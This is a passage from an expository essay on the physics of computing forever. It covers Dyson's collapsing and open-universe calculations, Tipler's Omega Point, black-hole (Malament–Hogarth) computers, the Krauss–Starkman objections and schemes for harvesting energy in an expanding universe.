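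Jordan instead proposes limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel. If the qubits are an atom's width apart, light takes 3×10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbors, so the step-halving machine fails at step 62. The energy it needs by then is still tiny. To continue, its qubits would have to be closer together, and smaller structures need more energy. Confining something to a length L takes an energy of about ħc/L, and light crosses that length in a time Δt = L/c. The energy needed is therefore about ħ/Δt, which is close to the Margolus–Levitin value and also doubles whenever the step halves.

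This is an estimate, not a theorem. Jordan warns that near the Planck scale it may be unclear what it means for two qubits to be neighbours. Jordan's objection shows that the energy limit must be combined with limits on size and signal speed, but the step-halving machine reaches those limits too, so the objection doesn't give it a way to finish.

### Dyson's calculation for a collapsing universe

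A universe that stopped expanding and fell back on itself would become hotter and denser without limit. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought this would be fatal, though it might seem to suit a computer that needs ever more energy. In *Time Without End* (1979), he measured a being's life by subjective time, which depends on how much it thinks. He assumed that a being thinks at a speed proportional to its temperature θ. The energy it dissipates per thought is also proportional to θ, so its power consumption rises as θ².

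Let τ be the time left before the final collapse. In Dyson's simple model, the temperature of the background radiation rises as τ^(−2/3). A being can't get rid of waste heat if it is colder than its surroundings, so suppose it stays close to the background temperature. Its remaining subjective time and the energy it needs are then proportional to

∫τ^(−2/3) dτ, which is finite, and ∫τ^(−4/3) dτ, which is infinite.

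Whenever the time left falls by another factor of a thousand, the being lives through a tenth as much subjective time as in the previous stage but uses ten times as much energy. It would therefore use infinite energy to live for a finite subjective time. Near a real collapse, radiation would outweigh matter and the temperature would rise as τ^(−1/2). The energy used would still grow without limit, but much more slowly.

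Dyson concluded that no biological clock could speed up fast enough to fit infinite subjective time into a finite universe. But his own formulas allow it if the being heats up faster than the background. If its temperature rises as 1/τ, its subjective time is infinite. The energy is infinite as well, and no other schedule can avoid this, because over any finite time T

(∫θ dt)² ≤ T∫θ² dt.

If the left side is infinite, the right side must be too, so Dyson's conclusion holds only if the supply of energy is finite. He preferred to look for a way to escape the collapse, and wondered whether intelligent life could break open a closed universe so that part of it expanded for ever.

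### Tipler's Omega Point

Another physicist, Frank Tipler, believes the collapse itself would supply unlimited energy. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he claims that the total energy of a closed universe (one with finite volume and no edge) is exactly zero, because the positive energy of matter and radiation balances the negative energy of gravity. As the universe shrinks towards zero size, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy can rise without limit while the total stays at zero.

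A computer can't use energy if everything around it is at the same temperature, so Tipler's scheme depends on the universe collapsing unevenly. If space shrinks to half its length along one axis but not the others, light travelling along that axis has half the wavelength and twice the energy. The sky is then twice as hot in that direction, and an ideal engine running between the hot and cold directions could convert half the heat it absorbs into work. Wikipedia's *Talk:Omega Point (Tipler)/Archive 1*, an anonymous discussion, identifies such temperature differences as Tipler's source of usable energy. *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* finds a similar source in universes that expand unevenly forever.

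The parts of the computer would also have to stay in contact with one another. In an ordinary collapse, distant regions run out of time to exchange signals before the end. Tipler proposes that intelligent life would steer the collapse so that light could travel all the way round the universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. All regions could then keep exchanging signals until the universe ended in what Tipler calls the Omega Point. Each circuit would be one tick of a clock, so life would experience infinite time even though an ordinary clock would measure a finite time to the end.

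Memory would also have to grow without limit. The Bekenstein bound on memory is proportional to energy times radius. As the universe's radius R shrinks, the total energy of radiation rises only as 1/R, so radiation alone would leave the bound constant. The energy of uneven collapse rises roughly as 1/R³, so it can raise the bound without limit. This assumes that the bound applies to a whole universe, which Bekenstein did not claim.

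The scheme therefore needs a closed universe that eventually collapses, and life that can steer the collapse. Life must also be present throughout the universe, which the secularist website Internet Infidels lists among the theory's basic assumptions in a notice of Tipler's 1994 book, *The Physics of Immortality*. Some kind of hardware must also keep working at temperatures that destroy atoms, then nuclei, and eventually every structure known to physics.

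The cosmologists George Ellis and D. H. Coule objected that the memory would shrink to nothing. They used a different form of the information bound, which limits information in proportion to the area surrounding a region, so the limit falls to zero as the universe collapses. Tipler replies in *Genesis* that this form applies only where there are horizons. If it applied to the whole collapsing universe, the limit would fall below the entropy already present once the radiation reached an energy of about 5×10⁴ gigaelectronvolts. Entropy would then have to decrease, violating the second law of thermodynamics at energies far below the Planck scale. This is a good reason to doubt the area bound in a closed universe, but it doesn't show that a computer could store unlimited information there, which would still require eliminating the horizons.

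Tipler acknowledges in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) that the starting conditions for a universe to lose its horizons have "measure zero", meaning that a universe with randomly chosen conditions would have no chance of losing them. The collapse is also chaotic, so tiny errors in steering it would grow, and life would have to make infinitely many corrections.

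Tipler treats the improbability as evidence that life must survive. He argues that if the universe expanded forever, black holes could evaporate completely, which would destroy information and violate the laws of quantum mechanics. He concludes that the universe must collapse, and that only life can make it collapse without horizons. But Lloyd describes work in string theory suggesting that evaporating black holes release their information, and if they do, Tipler's argument fails at its first step. Even if Tipler had found a real conflict between physical laws, physicists would be more likely to revise one of the laws than to infer that intelligent life must prevent the conflict.

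Observations also count against the theory. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Tipler accepts that if this continued for ever, life would die out and the theory would be false. He argues that future civilisations will stop the acceleration by converting matter into energy, because he believes that the excess of matter over antimatter causes it. Standard cosmology makes no such connection. The conversion would reverse the process that created matter in the early universe and release all of the matter's mass-energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7%. It would have to happen everywhere, including regions that our descendants could never reach, so Tipler predicts other civilisations about 10 billion light years apart.

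Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, reports that Tipler still regards the theory as falsifiable physics. It makes testable predictions, such as unusual behaviour by the cosmic background radiation when it passes through poor conductors. The infinite part of the computation is much harder to test. Only finitely many circuits of light can happen before the last Planck time begins, and all the rest happen after that, so Tipler has to rely on known physics at the same scale where it stopped applying to the step-halving machine.

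According to *Energy requirements of the singularity*, we don't seem to live in an Omega Point universe. The paper also discusses whether a civilisation could arrange a small collapse of the right kind, which might allow infinite experience inside it, but no results could ever come out.

### Watching an endless computation from a black hole

In the black-hole proposal, a computer runs at an ordinary speed for infinite time, and an observer travels to a place from which the computer's entire future is visible. A spacetime that allows this is called a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. The computer follows a path along which infinite time passes, and signals from every point on that path can reach a single event, which the observer can get to in a finite time. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), Hogarth proved that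 such spacetimes can exist in theory.

Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe a computer that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. It derives one theorem after another and sends a signal only if it finds a contradiction. An ordinary user who has received no signal can never rule out a later one, but an observer who reaches the Malament–Hogarth event without receiving a signal knows that none will ever come. The observer could learn in the same way whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no ordinary program can determine this in every case.

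A rotating black hole has this geometry, at least in the exact solution of Einstein's equations that describes one in empty space. It has two horizons, at radii

r = m ± √(m² − a²),

where m is the hole's mass and a measures its spin, both expressed as lengths. For a hole of ten million solar masses with a = 0.6m, the outer horizon is at 27 million kilometres and the inner one at 3 million. The computer stays outside on a circular orbit. The observer falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner horizon in a finite time, and every signal the computer ever sends arrives before then. Neither of them needs a rocket. The singularity at the centre is a ring, which the observer can avoid.

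The black hole must have spin or electric charge. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that charge can take the place of spin. Without either, an observer who falls in hits the singularity before signals sent after a certain time can catch up, so the observer doesn't see the entire future of the universe, though people often imagine otherwise.

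The observer's trip may be short, but the computer still has to run for ever. *Closed Timelike Curves in Relativistic Computation* (2011) notes that the computer can be arbitrarily slow, but calls the scheme "an infinitely expensive project". The computer has to correct its errors for ever, and it needs memory that grows without limit if its search never ends. A black hole reduces neither requirement. Maintaining the computer's orbit may also take energy. Etesi and Németi cite calculations suggesting that the orbit is stable enough to maintain for ever with little effort, but Dyson points out that every orbiting object loses energy by giving off gravitational waves. Over infinite time, even a tiny loss would bring the computer down unless something kept pushing it back up.

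### Blueshift and instability

If the computer sent one pulse a second for ever, infinitely many pulses would have to reach the observer in a finite time. They would arrive closer and closer together, and the light's wavelength would shorten too, so its energy would rise without limit, which is called the blueshift problem. For the ten-million-solar-mass hole, the energy of arriving light doubles with every 17 seconds of the computer's time, and each 17 seconds of signals takes half as long to arrive as the previous 17. The observer therefore sees something much like the step-halving machine. After about 150 halvings, less than a Planck time remains before the observer reaches the inner horizon, and the observer has seen only about 43 minutes of the computer's work since entering the hole. A hole a thousand times heavier would extend this to a month. The rest of the infinite computation would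 arrive within the last Planck time.

Etesi and Németi discuss a version of this difficulty, in which the observer has to detect ever shorter signals and time them ever more precisely. They argue that a clock can become more precise as the time left shrinks, but concede that the scheme may fail if the Planck time is the shortest meaningful interval. This objection would not apply in classical physics, which has no shortest interval.

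The computer can avoid burning the observer with its signals by sending just one short message, but it can't stop other light from falling into the hole. Blueshift would amplify even slight disturbances near the inner horizon until the curvature of spacetime became infinite there, an effect that physicists call mass inflation. Even so, the observer might not be crushed. Etesi and Németi cite the physicist Amos Ori, who calculated that in a hole of ten million solar masses, a million years after the disturbance began, tidal forces would stretch an object by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. Lior Burko and Ori also found that the effects of the radiation would be finite, though its most energetic photons might create large numbers of particles. Etesi and Németi concluded in 2002 that the observer could survive in theory, but all of these results apply classical physics to a region where quantum effects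 might dominate.

The observer might also receive a false signal. Events at the inner horizon don't follow from conditions outside the hole, so a flash of light there might have come from a singularity rather than the computer. The philosopher John Earman argued that telling the two apart would take infinite precision. Etesi and Németi propose using an agreed code and checking any message that arrives. If the message reports a contradiction, the observer can repeat the computer's derivation up to that point, which takes only finite time.

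All Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are unpredictable in this way. Many physicists suspect that such unpredictability can't occur in nature, a conjecture known as strong cosmic censorship. If they are right, the inner horizon of a real black hole can't be the smooth boundary that appears in the exact solution, and no realistic spacetime has the Malament–Hogarth property. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) uses the property to study one version of this conjecture.

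Real black holes also slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, and one of ten million solar masses would disappear after about 10⁸⁸ years. The computer could keep working after that, but there would be no black hole left from which to watch it. Etesi and Németi accept that evaporation may defeat their scheme.

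## Dyson's hibernating civilisation in an open universe

A computer that never has to finish can save energy by slowing down, and it needs less energy for each erasure as the universe cools. In an open universe, gravity is too weak to stop the expansion, so time never ends and the background radiation cools towards absolute zero. In a 1979 paper, Dyson found no way to live for ever in a collapsing universe, but argued that a society in an open one could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. This requires infinite subjective time and a finite total of dissipated energy, which Freese and Kinney call Dyson's condition in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. Dyson wrote two decades before astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, so his calculation leaves out dark energy.

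### The scaling hypothesis

Dyson began by asking whether consciousness depends on a particular substance or only on a structure. If it needs flesh and blood, it also needs liquid water and a steady supply of power, which would eventually use up any finite store of energy. He assumed that structure is enough, in which case a computer could be conscious, as could a cloud of electrically charged dust like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

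Under Dyson's "biological scaling hypothesis", a copy of a living creature with every energy multiplied by the same factor λ, in surroundings λ times as hot, would have exactly the same experiences as the original, but λ times as fast. The Schrödinger equation, iħ dψ/dt = Hψ, makes this plausible. It describes how a quantum state ψ changes with time, and H stands for the system's energies. If they all halve, the system passes through the same sequence of states but takes twice as long.

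Dyson was comparing different lizards, each built to work at its own temperature, rather than describing one lizard on a cold morning, whose metabolism slows exponentially as its temperature falls. He knew of no way to test the hypothesis, and he couldn't say whether nerves, eyes or muscles have low-temperature equivalents. Atoms have fixed energy levels, so an engineer couldn't simply scale down every energy and would need to find new materials or arrangements.

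If thinking speed is proportional to temperature, subjective time is

u = (1/300) ∫ T dt,

with T in kelvin and t in seconds. A person at about 300 kelvin therefore has one "moment of consciousness" per second. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson calls the creature's complexity. A person who gives off 200 watts has a Q of about 10²³ bits, and humanity as a whole has about 10³³. Getting rid of each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, so the power a society needs is

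P = (kT ln 2) × Q × (T/300),

which is proportional to T², as in his calculation for a collapsing universe. Krauss and Starkman question whether all of a person's 200 watts should count towards awareness, since much of it supports other bodily functions. A smaller Q would reduce the energy total in proportion, but would not affect whether it was finite.

### Why cooling alone fails

If the society's temperature falls as t^(−p), its subjective time is infinite when p is at most 1, and its total energy use is finite when p is more than ½. A temperature falling as t^(−0.6) would satisfy both conditions. It would also stay above the temperature of the background radiation, which falls as t^(−2/3) while matter dominates the universe and later, in an open universe, as 1/t.

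The difficulty is getting rid of the waste heat. In empty space the society can only radiate it away, and Dyson proved that N electrons at temperature T can radiate no more than

2.84 N α(kT)³/(ħmc²),

where m is the mass of an electron and α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electric force. This limit falls as T³, whereas the usual formula for a hot body gives T⁴. The usual formula describes an opaque body, which absorbs most of the radiation from its own interior. Dyson's ideal radiator is so thin that radiation escapes from every part of it. Other kinds of radiation don't help. Krauss and Starkman note that neutrinos and gravitational waves fall off even faster at low temperatures, and that a cold body emits almost no particles that have mass.

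Each time the temperature falls to a tenth, the society produces a hundredth as much heat but can radiate only a thousandth as much. Below some temperature, it can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it. Dyson put this minimum at (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin, which comes to 10⁻²¹ kelvin for humanity if its radiator contains as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, about 10⁴². Later papers repeat the figure, but it seems to be an arithmetical error. With standard values for the constants, Dyson's formula gives about (Q/N) × 0.005 kelvin, or 5×10⁻¹² kelvin for humanity.

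The correction does not change the argument, because with any minimum temperature, a finite store of energy would eventually run out. At 5×10⁻¹² kelvin, one moment of consciousness would take almost two million years, and the whole of humanity would need only about 10⁻¹⁵ watts, but it would need that power for ever.

### Thinking part of the time

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society thinks for a fraction g of the time and cools its thinking parts until they almost stop for the rest. Its radiator stays warm throughout, so it can spend the whole cycle shedding the heat from the short active period.

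Average power is now proportional to gT². If g falls in proportion to T, average power falls as T³, as fast as the power the radiator can emit. For example, a society that has cooled from 300 to 3 kelvin is awake 1% of the time and thinks at 1% of its original speed while awake. On average, it thinks at one ten-thousandth of its original rate and uses a millionth of its original power.

With T and g both falling as t^(−p), subjective time grows as the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is at most ½. Total energy is the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is more than ⅓. Dyson chose an exponent between these limits, p = 3/8. If t₀ is the present age of the universe and P₀ the society's present power, then

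u = 4t₀(t/t₀)^(1/4), in moments of consciousness, and

P = P₀(t/t₀)^(−9/8).

Subjective time grows without limit, although each doubling takes about sixteen times as long as the last. The total energy used from now on is 8P₀t₀, which is what the society would use at its present power, P₀, in eight times the present age of the universe, t₀.

| Age of universe (present = 1) | Temperature (kelvin) | Share of time awake | Subjective time from now (present age of universe = 1) | Share of energy used |
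|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁴ | 9.5 | 3.2% | 36 | 68% |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 | 0.1% | 396 | 90% |
| 10¹⁶ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 1 in a million | 40,000 | 99% |
| 10²⁴ | 3×10⁻⁷ | 1 in a billion | 4 million | 99.9% |

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity would need a total of 6×10³⁷ ergs, or 6×10³⁰ joules, which he said the Sun radiates in eight hours. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* (Vaas 2006) repeats the comparison, but at its output of 3.83×10²⁶ watts, the Sun radiates that much in 4.4 hours. Dyson also rounded 4t₀ to 10¹⁸ seconds, which implies a universe 8 billion years old. With an age of 13.8 billion years, the total is about 10³¹ joules, or seven hours of sunlight. Replacing Dyson's rounded Q with a value based on the present population of about 8 billion people, at 200 watts each, reduces this to about four hours. Dyson estimated that the energy in one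 galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex as ours for ever.

Freese and Kinney considered whether quantum computers would change the result. Even if Q bits could be replaced with log₂ Q, a very optimistic assumption, the power would fall only by a constant factor, which would not change whether the total energy is finite.

Dyson also found that two distant societies could exchange messages for ever. If each had an antenna containing a kilogram of electrons, they could exchange an unlimited number of bits using about 10⁹ watt-years of energy, roughly what a large power station produces in a year. But the number of bits would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of time.

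### Alarm clocks

Krauss and Starkman accepted for the sake of argument that structure is enough for consciousness, but they denied that anything could hibernate forever. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock. If the clock obeys the scaling hypothesis, it has a complexity, and therefore a minimum temperature and power. The clock can't save energy by hibernating too, because it would then need another clock to wake it.

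A clock that used no power while waiting would avoid this problem. In a Scientific American article, Krauss and Starkman describe one made of two balls that drift together and ring a bell when they collide. Longer waits require slower balls, and eventually Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes their positions and speeds too uncertain to guarantee a collision.

This would take an extremely long time, partly because the society could take short naps. In Dyson's example, one moment of thought takes (t/t₀)^(3/8) seconds and the society has to sleep about (t/t₀)^(3/8) times as long as it is awake. The shortest useful nap therefore lasts (t/t₀)^(3/4) seconds, which is only 17 minutes when the universe is 10,000 times its present age. Quantum mechanics spreads out the position of a freely drifting ball of mass m by at least √(ħτ/m) over a time τ. A one-kilogram ball would take about 10²⁴ years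 to spread by five centimetres, which is about enough to miss the other ball. Naps wouldn't last that long until the universe was about 10⁵² years old. Heavier balls would work for longer, but a society with a finite amount of matter can't keep making them heavier.

The clock needn't use much energy either. If ringing the bell takes a few kT, it adds the equivalent of a few bits to the 10³³ that each moment of thought already produces, and the total stays finite for the same reason. Krauss and Starkman argue that even such a clock would exhaust the energy supply, but their argument depends on the claim that a finite system runs out of energy states.

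Breakdowns are a more serious problem. If every hibernation carries the same small risk that the alarm will fail, it is certain to fail eventually, and nobody will be awake to repair it. The risk would have to keep falling fast enough for its sum over all hibernations to stay finite, as with the error rate of a reversible computer. Cooling makes thermal failures rarer, but it doesn't prevent quantum tunnelling, in which atoms pass through barriers they lack the energy to get over. Krauss and Starkman add that contact with the surroundings can suppress tunnelling, but a hibernating society has to isolate itself.

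Dyson himself estimates that tunnelling makes solid objects flow like liquids over about 10⁶⁵ years. A society could rebuild its clock each time it woke, but once the universe was about 10¹⁰⁷ years old, even the shortest useful hibernation would outlast a solid clock. The objection therefore applies to any clock made of a fixed amount of solid matter. Krauss and Starkman concede that another kind of clock, perhaps part of the organism itself, might avoid the quantum limits, but nobody had proposed a mechanism.

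### Contact with the background radiation

The society would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Expansion spreads out the photons of the background radiation, and in a matter-dominated universe their density falls as 1/t². A fixed number of electrons can therefore absorb only finitely many of them, even over infinite time. Half of the photons they will receive from now on arrive before the universe doubles in age. After enough time, the society will probably never absorb another.

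Krauss and Starkman conclude that the society could no longer stay in thermal equilibrium, which reversible computation would require. But Dyson's society doesn't compute reversibly. It only has to emit photons, not absorb them, and it can do that under an empty sky. Under Dyson's schedule it emits infinitely many, because their number depends on T² and their total energy on T³.

Their other objection to the radiator is stronger. A body can emit a photon only by dropping to a lower energy level. When kT is much smaller than the gap between levels, almost none of its electrons are in the higher level, and emission falls exponentially. Dyson's T³ limit then greatly overstates how much heat the radiator can lose. Krauss and Starkman expect this to happen once the wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the radiator. At 3×10⁻⁷ kelvin, the wavelength is about ten kilometres.

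The radiator would have to grow to avoid this, because the wavelength increases as 1/T, or as t^(3/8) in Dyson's example. The universe expands faster than that, so the required growth isn't absurd, but the society would have to spread a fixed number of electrons over an ever larger volume and still use them as a single radiator.

### Running out of lower energy states

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument applies to any finite system, whether or not it hibernates. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, so an infinite number of erasures requires an infinite series of ever lower states. Finite energy could be enough if the steps kept getting smaller, but a finite system has a lowest state and a definite gap between that state and the next one up. Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, compares each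 new thought to a step down a ladder with a limited number of rungs.

Dyson was delighted by the challenge and spent two years arguing with them by e-mail. According to the abstract of his NASA Goddard talk, *Life in the Universe*, both sides agreed that life is a material system that uses information to organise its activities, but they disagreed about whether the information had to be digital. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson accepted their conclusion for digital life and for any system that keeps its information in a fixed volume. Once such a system's thermal energy fell far below the gap between its energy levels, it would be frozen in its lowest states, still able to hold information but no longer able to process it.

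His counterexample was a cloud of dust like Hoyle's, which processes information through the positions and motions of its grains. Each grain may be in its own lowest state, but the cloud still has a temperature because the grains move about at random. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so if the cloud's radius R doubles, its temperature halves. The grains' momentum is proportional to √T, and therefore falls as R^(−1/2). The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to the available volume times the cube of its momentum, or

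R³ × (R^(−1/2))³ = R^(3/2).

Every doubling of the radius gives each grain about 2.8 times as many states, or another 1.5 bits. The gaps between a grain's energy levels shrink as 1/R² while the temperature falls only as 1/R, so the cloud never freezes.

The cloud wouldn't be an exact scaled copy of its earlier form. A grain travelling at a speed proportional to R^(−1/2) takes a time proportional to R^(3/2) to cross the cloud. If thinking depends on such movements, its speed falls as T^(3/2), faster than the scaling hypothesis allows. Dyson's result still holds, because each thought produces heat in proportion to T and the radiator can remove heat at a rate proportional to T³. The society can therefore think at an average rate proportional to T² by staying awake for more of the time.

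Making the cloud expand is harder than Dyson's short account suggests. A cloud held together by gravity or electric attraction shrinks and heats up when it loses energy, as a young star does, so the society would have to supply energy to make it expand and cool. The total is finite, because it can't exceed the energy needed to pull the cloud apart completely. But nobody, including Dyson, has designed a cloud that could process information and radiate heat while its grains moved ever further apart.

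Krauss and Starkman replied that "over the long haul life is digital", and Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether a creature like the cloud can exist. In a later essay in Creative Nonfiction, *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, Krauss accepts that endless thought on finite energy would be possible if the gaps between energy levels kept shrinking. The argument therefore rules out infinite computation by a machine of fixed size, but not by a fixed amount of matter that can keep expanding.

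Freese and Kinney base a different reply on the size of the horizon. A wave longer than the distance to the horizon no longer behaves as a quantum wave, so the horizon sets a minimum energy of about ħc divided by that distance, or about 2×10⁻⁵² joules for a horizon 18 billion light years away. Freese and Kinney agree that a finite system must reach its lowest state if the horizon stays fixed. But if the horizon keeps receding, the minimum energy keeps falling and new, lower states become available forever.

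Freese and Kinney call this argument speculative and doubt whether such a system would be finite. Krauss and Starkman had already rejected a similar argument. A machine can emit photons of ever lower energy, but in their view these don't count as new states of the machine, because it can't hold the photons inside a limited volume. Freese and Kinney's reply shows that the universe need not set a permanent minimum energy, but a machine could use the new states only if it kept growing too.

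### Forgetting and repeating

Krauss and Starkman also argue that a society with a finite amount of matter has a finite memory and must erase old thoughts to make room for new ones, so it cannot compute for ever without dissipating energy. Dyson's argument doesn't rely on avoiding dissipation. His society produces Q bits of entropy at every moment, and his energy total already includes the heat it must give off to get rid of them. Since erasing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, a finite amount of energy can be enough for infinitely many erasures as T falls towards zero.

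Infinitely many erasures use up infinite negentropy, which the expansion of an open universe can provide. Noyes and Lindesay, in *Scientific Eschatology*, point out that even a fixed amount of energy has no maximum entropy if it can spread through an unlimited volume. They conclude that Dyson's scheme was a real possibility on his assumptions, but that a permanent horizon would rule it out by limiting entropy.

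A society with a fixed number of memory states would still eventually repeat itself. Dyson thought immortality was hardly worth having if one had to forget one's origins, and he proposed an analog memory that could keep growing. For example, a society could store a number as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, the number of significant digits to which it could measure the angle would grow as log t. Precise measurements of atomic frequencies could work the same way.

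This memory grows extremely slowly. If the precision of a measurement improves in proportion to time, each angle gains one bit whenever the age of the universe doubles. By the time the universe was 10¹⁰⁰ times its present age, each angle would have gained only 332 bits. Dyson admitted that such a memory would severely limit how fast the society could add to its permanent knowledge. Analog values also drift. If a passing star disturbs one of the pair, the angle changes, and unlike a 0 or a 1, it has no standard value to be restored to.

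Even so, a memory that grows as log t is enough to avoid repetition. The number of moments the society has lived through grows as t^(1/4), so the number of binary digits needed to count them rises by only a quarter of a digit each time the age of the universe doubles. A single angle that worked as Dyson described would provide four times as many digits as needed. With such an analog memory, the society could live for ever and always have new thoughts, though it would forget almost everything it had ever thought. The objection from finite memory therefore depends on the memory being digital, or at least fixed in size.

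### How long matter would last

All of this requires matter that lasts for ever. Dyson assumed that protons never decay, but before publication he added a note that several new theories predicted they would. Nobody has seen a proton decay. If protons do decay, all ordinary matter will eventually turn into radiation, and neither a machine nor a dust cloud could survive.

Even if protons are stable, large objects would not last for ever. Dyson calculated that quantum tunnelling would turn all ordinary matter into iron within about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. Much later, large objects would collapse into black holes and evaporate. The timing depends on the smallest possible mass of a black hole, which physicists don't know. If there is no minimum, all matter would eventually disappear this way. Dyson thought the most likely minimum was the Planck mass, about 20 micrograms. In that case, objects as big as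 a person would disappear after 10^(10²⁶) years, but dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would last for ever.

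## Whether an infinite supply of energy could be collected

Dyson's society can live on a finite store of energy because it thinks ever more slowly. A computer that ran forever at a fixed speed, temperature and error rate would need an infinite supply, as would one whose speed grew without limit. An open universe can contain an infinite amount of matter, but a civilisation would have to reach that matter before expansion carried it away. Krauss and Starkman argue that in any expanding universe a civilisation could collect only a finite amount, though enough to sustain beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

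### A model of mining machines

Whether infinite energy is within reach depends on what fills the universe. If the density of the main ingredient falls as 1/aⁿ, where a is the scale factor and t is time, then a grows as t^(2/n) under Einstein's equations. For matter, n is 3, and for radiation it is 4. If n is less than 2, the expansion speeds up and a horizon puts infinite energy out of reach, so an infinite supply could be collected only if n is 2 or more. An open universe that has thinned until it is nearly empty behaves as if n were 2, so its scale factor grows in proportion to t.

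Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that puts all the energy it collects into building more collecting machines. Real machines would also need energy to run, which would leave less for building. The number of machines changes with time t as t^b, the mass of each as t^c, and their efficiency as t^d. Efficiency is the volume of space from which a kilogram of machine extracts energy each second. The density of that energy falls as t^(−s).

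The harvest per second is the product of these four quantities, so it changes as t^(b+c+d−s). The total mass of the machines changes as t^(b+c), which means that it grows at a rate proportional to t^(b+c−1). Machines can't gain mass faster than they collect energy, so if their total mass keeps growing, then

b + c − 1 ≤ b + c + d − s, or d ≥ s − 1.

Because b and c cancel, building more or bigger machines doesn't help unless each kilogram also becomes more efficient. If d is below s − 1, the total mass can't keep growing, and the harvest falls faster than 1/t, so its sum over all future time is finite.

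The table gives the efficiency needed for three kinds of energy. Some theories predict cosmic strings, which are extremely thin threads of energy left over from the early universe, but nobody has seen one.

| Energy collected | Universe | Density falls as | Efficiency must grow at least as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | Flat, mostly matter | 1/t² | t |
| Matter | Open, nearly empty | 1/t³ | t² |
| Radiation | Flat, mostly matter | 1/t^(8/3) | t^(5/3) |
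| Radiation | Open, nearly empty | 1/t⁴ | t³ |
| Cosmic strings | Open, nearly empty | 1/t² | t |

### Matter, radiation and cosmic strings

To keep collecting energy, a machine has to pull matter in. A short-range force can reach only the machine's neighbourhood, so the efficiency of collection soon stops growing. Electric forces reach further, but positive and negative charges cancel out. The remaining option is gravity, which draws matter in only where a region is denser than its surroundings. In an open universe, expansion eventually overcomes gravity on large scales, and only a finite mass ever falls towards the machine.

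In a flat universe made mostly of matter, ever larger structures might keep forming. Internal pressure stops a galaxy from collapsing completely, but Krauss and Starkman know of nothing that would stop a large enough structure from becoming a black hole. The density at which an object becomes a black hole falls as the square of its mass. The Sun would have to reach about 10¹⁹ kilograms per cubic metre, while an object with the mass of 140 million Suns would need only the density of water. A civilisation would therefore end up either in an isolated region with finite energy or inside a giant black hole.

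Radiation does arrive by itself. An absorbing sheet collects it in proportion to its area, so doubling the sheet's mass at best doubles the harvest, and the efficiency stays constant. A black hole does better, because the area of its horizon grows as the square of its mass. If E is its total energy, then in a flat universe made mostly of matter

dE/dt = K E² t^(−8/3),

where K is a constant. Since t^(−8/3) has a finite sum over all future time, the solution is

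E_final = E_start / (1 − E_start/E_critical).

A black hole that absorbs background radiation forever ends up with a finite amount of energy if it starts below the critical mass, which Krauss and Starkman put at roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. By their formula, a black hole as heavy as a trillion Suns would gain only a few times the mass of Jupiter. A black hole above the critical mass would have to start out larger than the horizon. It would also be a poor source of power, because the time a black hole takes to release its energy is proportional to the cube of its mass.

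Cosmic strings seem more promising, because a metre of string contains the same energy however much space expands. But a string that stretches across the universe can't fall into a machine, so to mine a stable string, a civilisation would have to create pairs of black holes, or of magnetic particles called monopoles, along it. The pairs would consume the string as they moved apart. Quantum mechanics also makes black-hole pairs appear on strings spontaneously. The length of string in the observable universe grows at most as a power of time, while these pairs eventually consume it exponentially fast, so the civilisation could mine only a finite length.

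### Towing black holes together

The machines in this model either wait for energy or collect what lies in their path. Frautschi (1982), in *Entropy in an Expanding Universe*, had already considered a civilisation that travels outwards and tows black holes home. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so merging two equal holes doubles their total entropy. If gravity binds nothing larger than a supercluster of galaxies, the largest black holes evaporate after about 10¹⁰⁶ years. The entropy of any region that expands with space then approaches a fixed limit, which Frautschi regards as a new form of heat death. A civilisation might avoid this by making ever larger black holes.

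The scheme needs a flat universe made mostly of matter, in which density falls as 1/t². Suppose the civilisation collects black holes from within a radius that grows as t^p. The mass inside grows as t^(3p−2), and the evaporation time of a single black hole of that mass grows as t^(9p−6). This time must grow in proportion to the age of the universe, because the holes would vanish before the civilisation could merge them if it were much shorter, and would release too little power if it were much longer. Setting 9p − 6 equal to 1 gives p = 7/9.

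Each time the universe's age increases a thousandfold, expansion stretches distances a hundredfold, but the civilisation's radius grows about 215-fold. The mass within it therefore rises tenfold, and the total energy grows without limit as t^(1/3). The energy needed for towing remains manageable because the required speed falls as t^(−2/9).

Frautschi's civilisation lies exactly on the threshold in the mining-machine model. The volume it gains each second, divided by the mass it already has, grows in proportion to t, the rate required for matter in a flat universe (see table). Krauss and Starkman didn't model towing, so their calculation doesn't rule out Frautschi's scheme.

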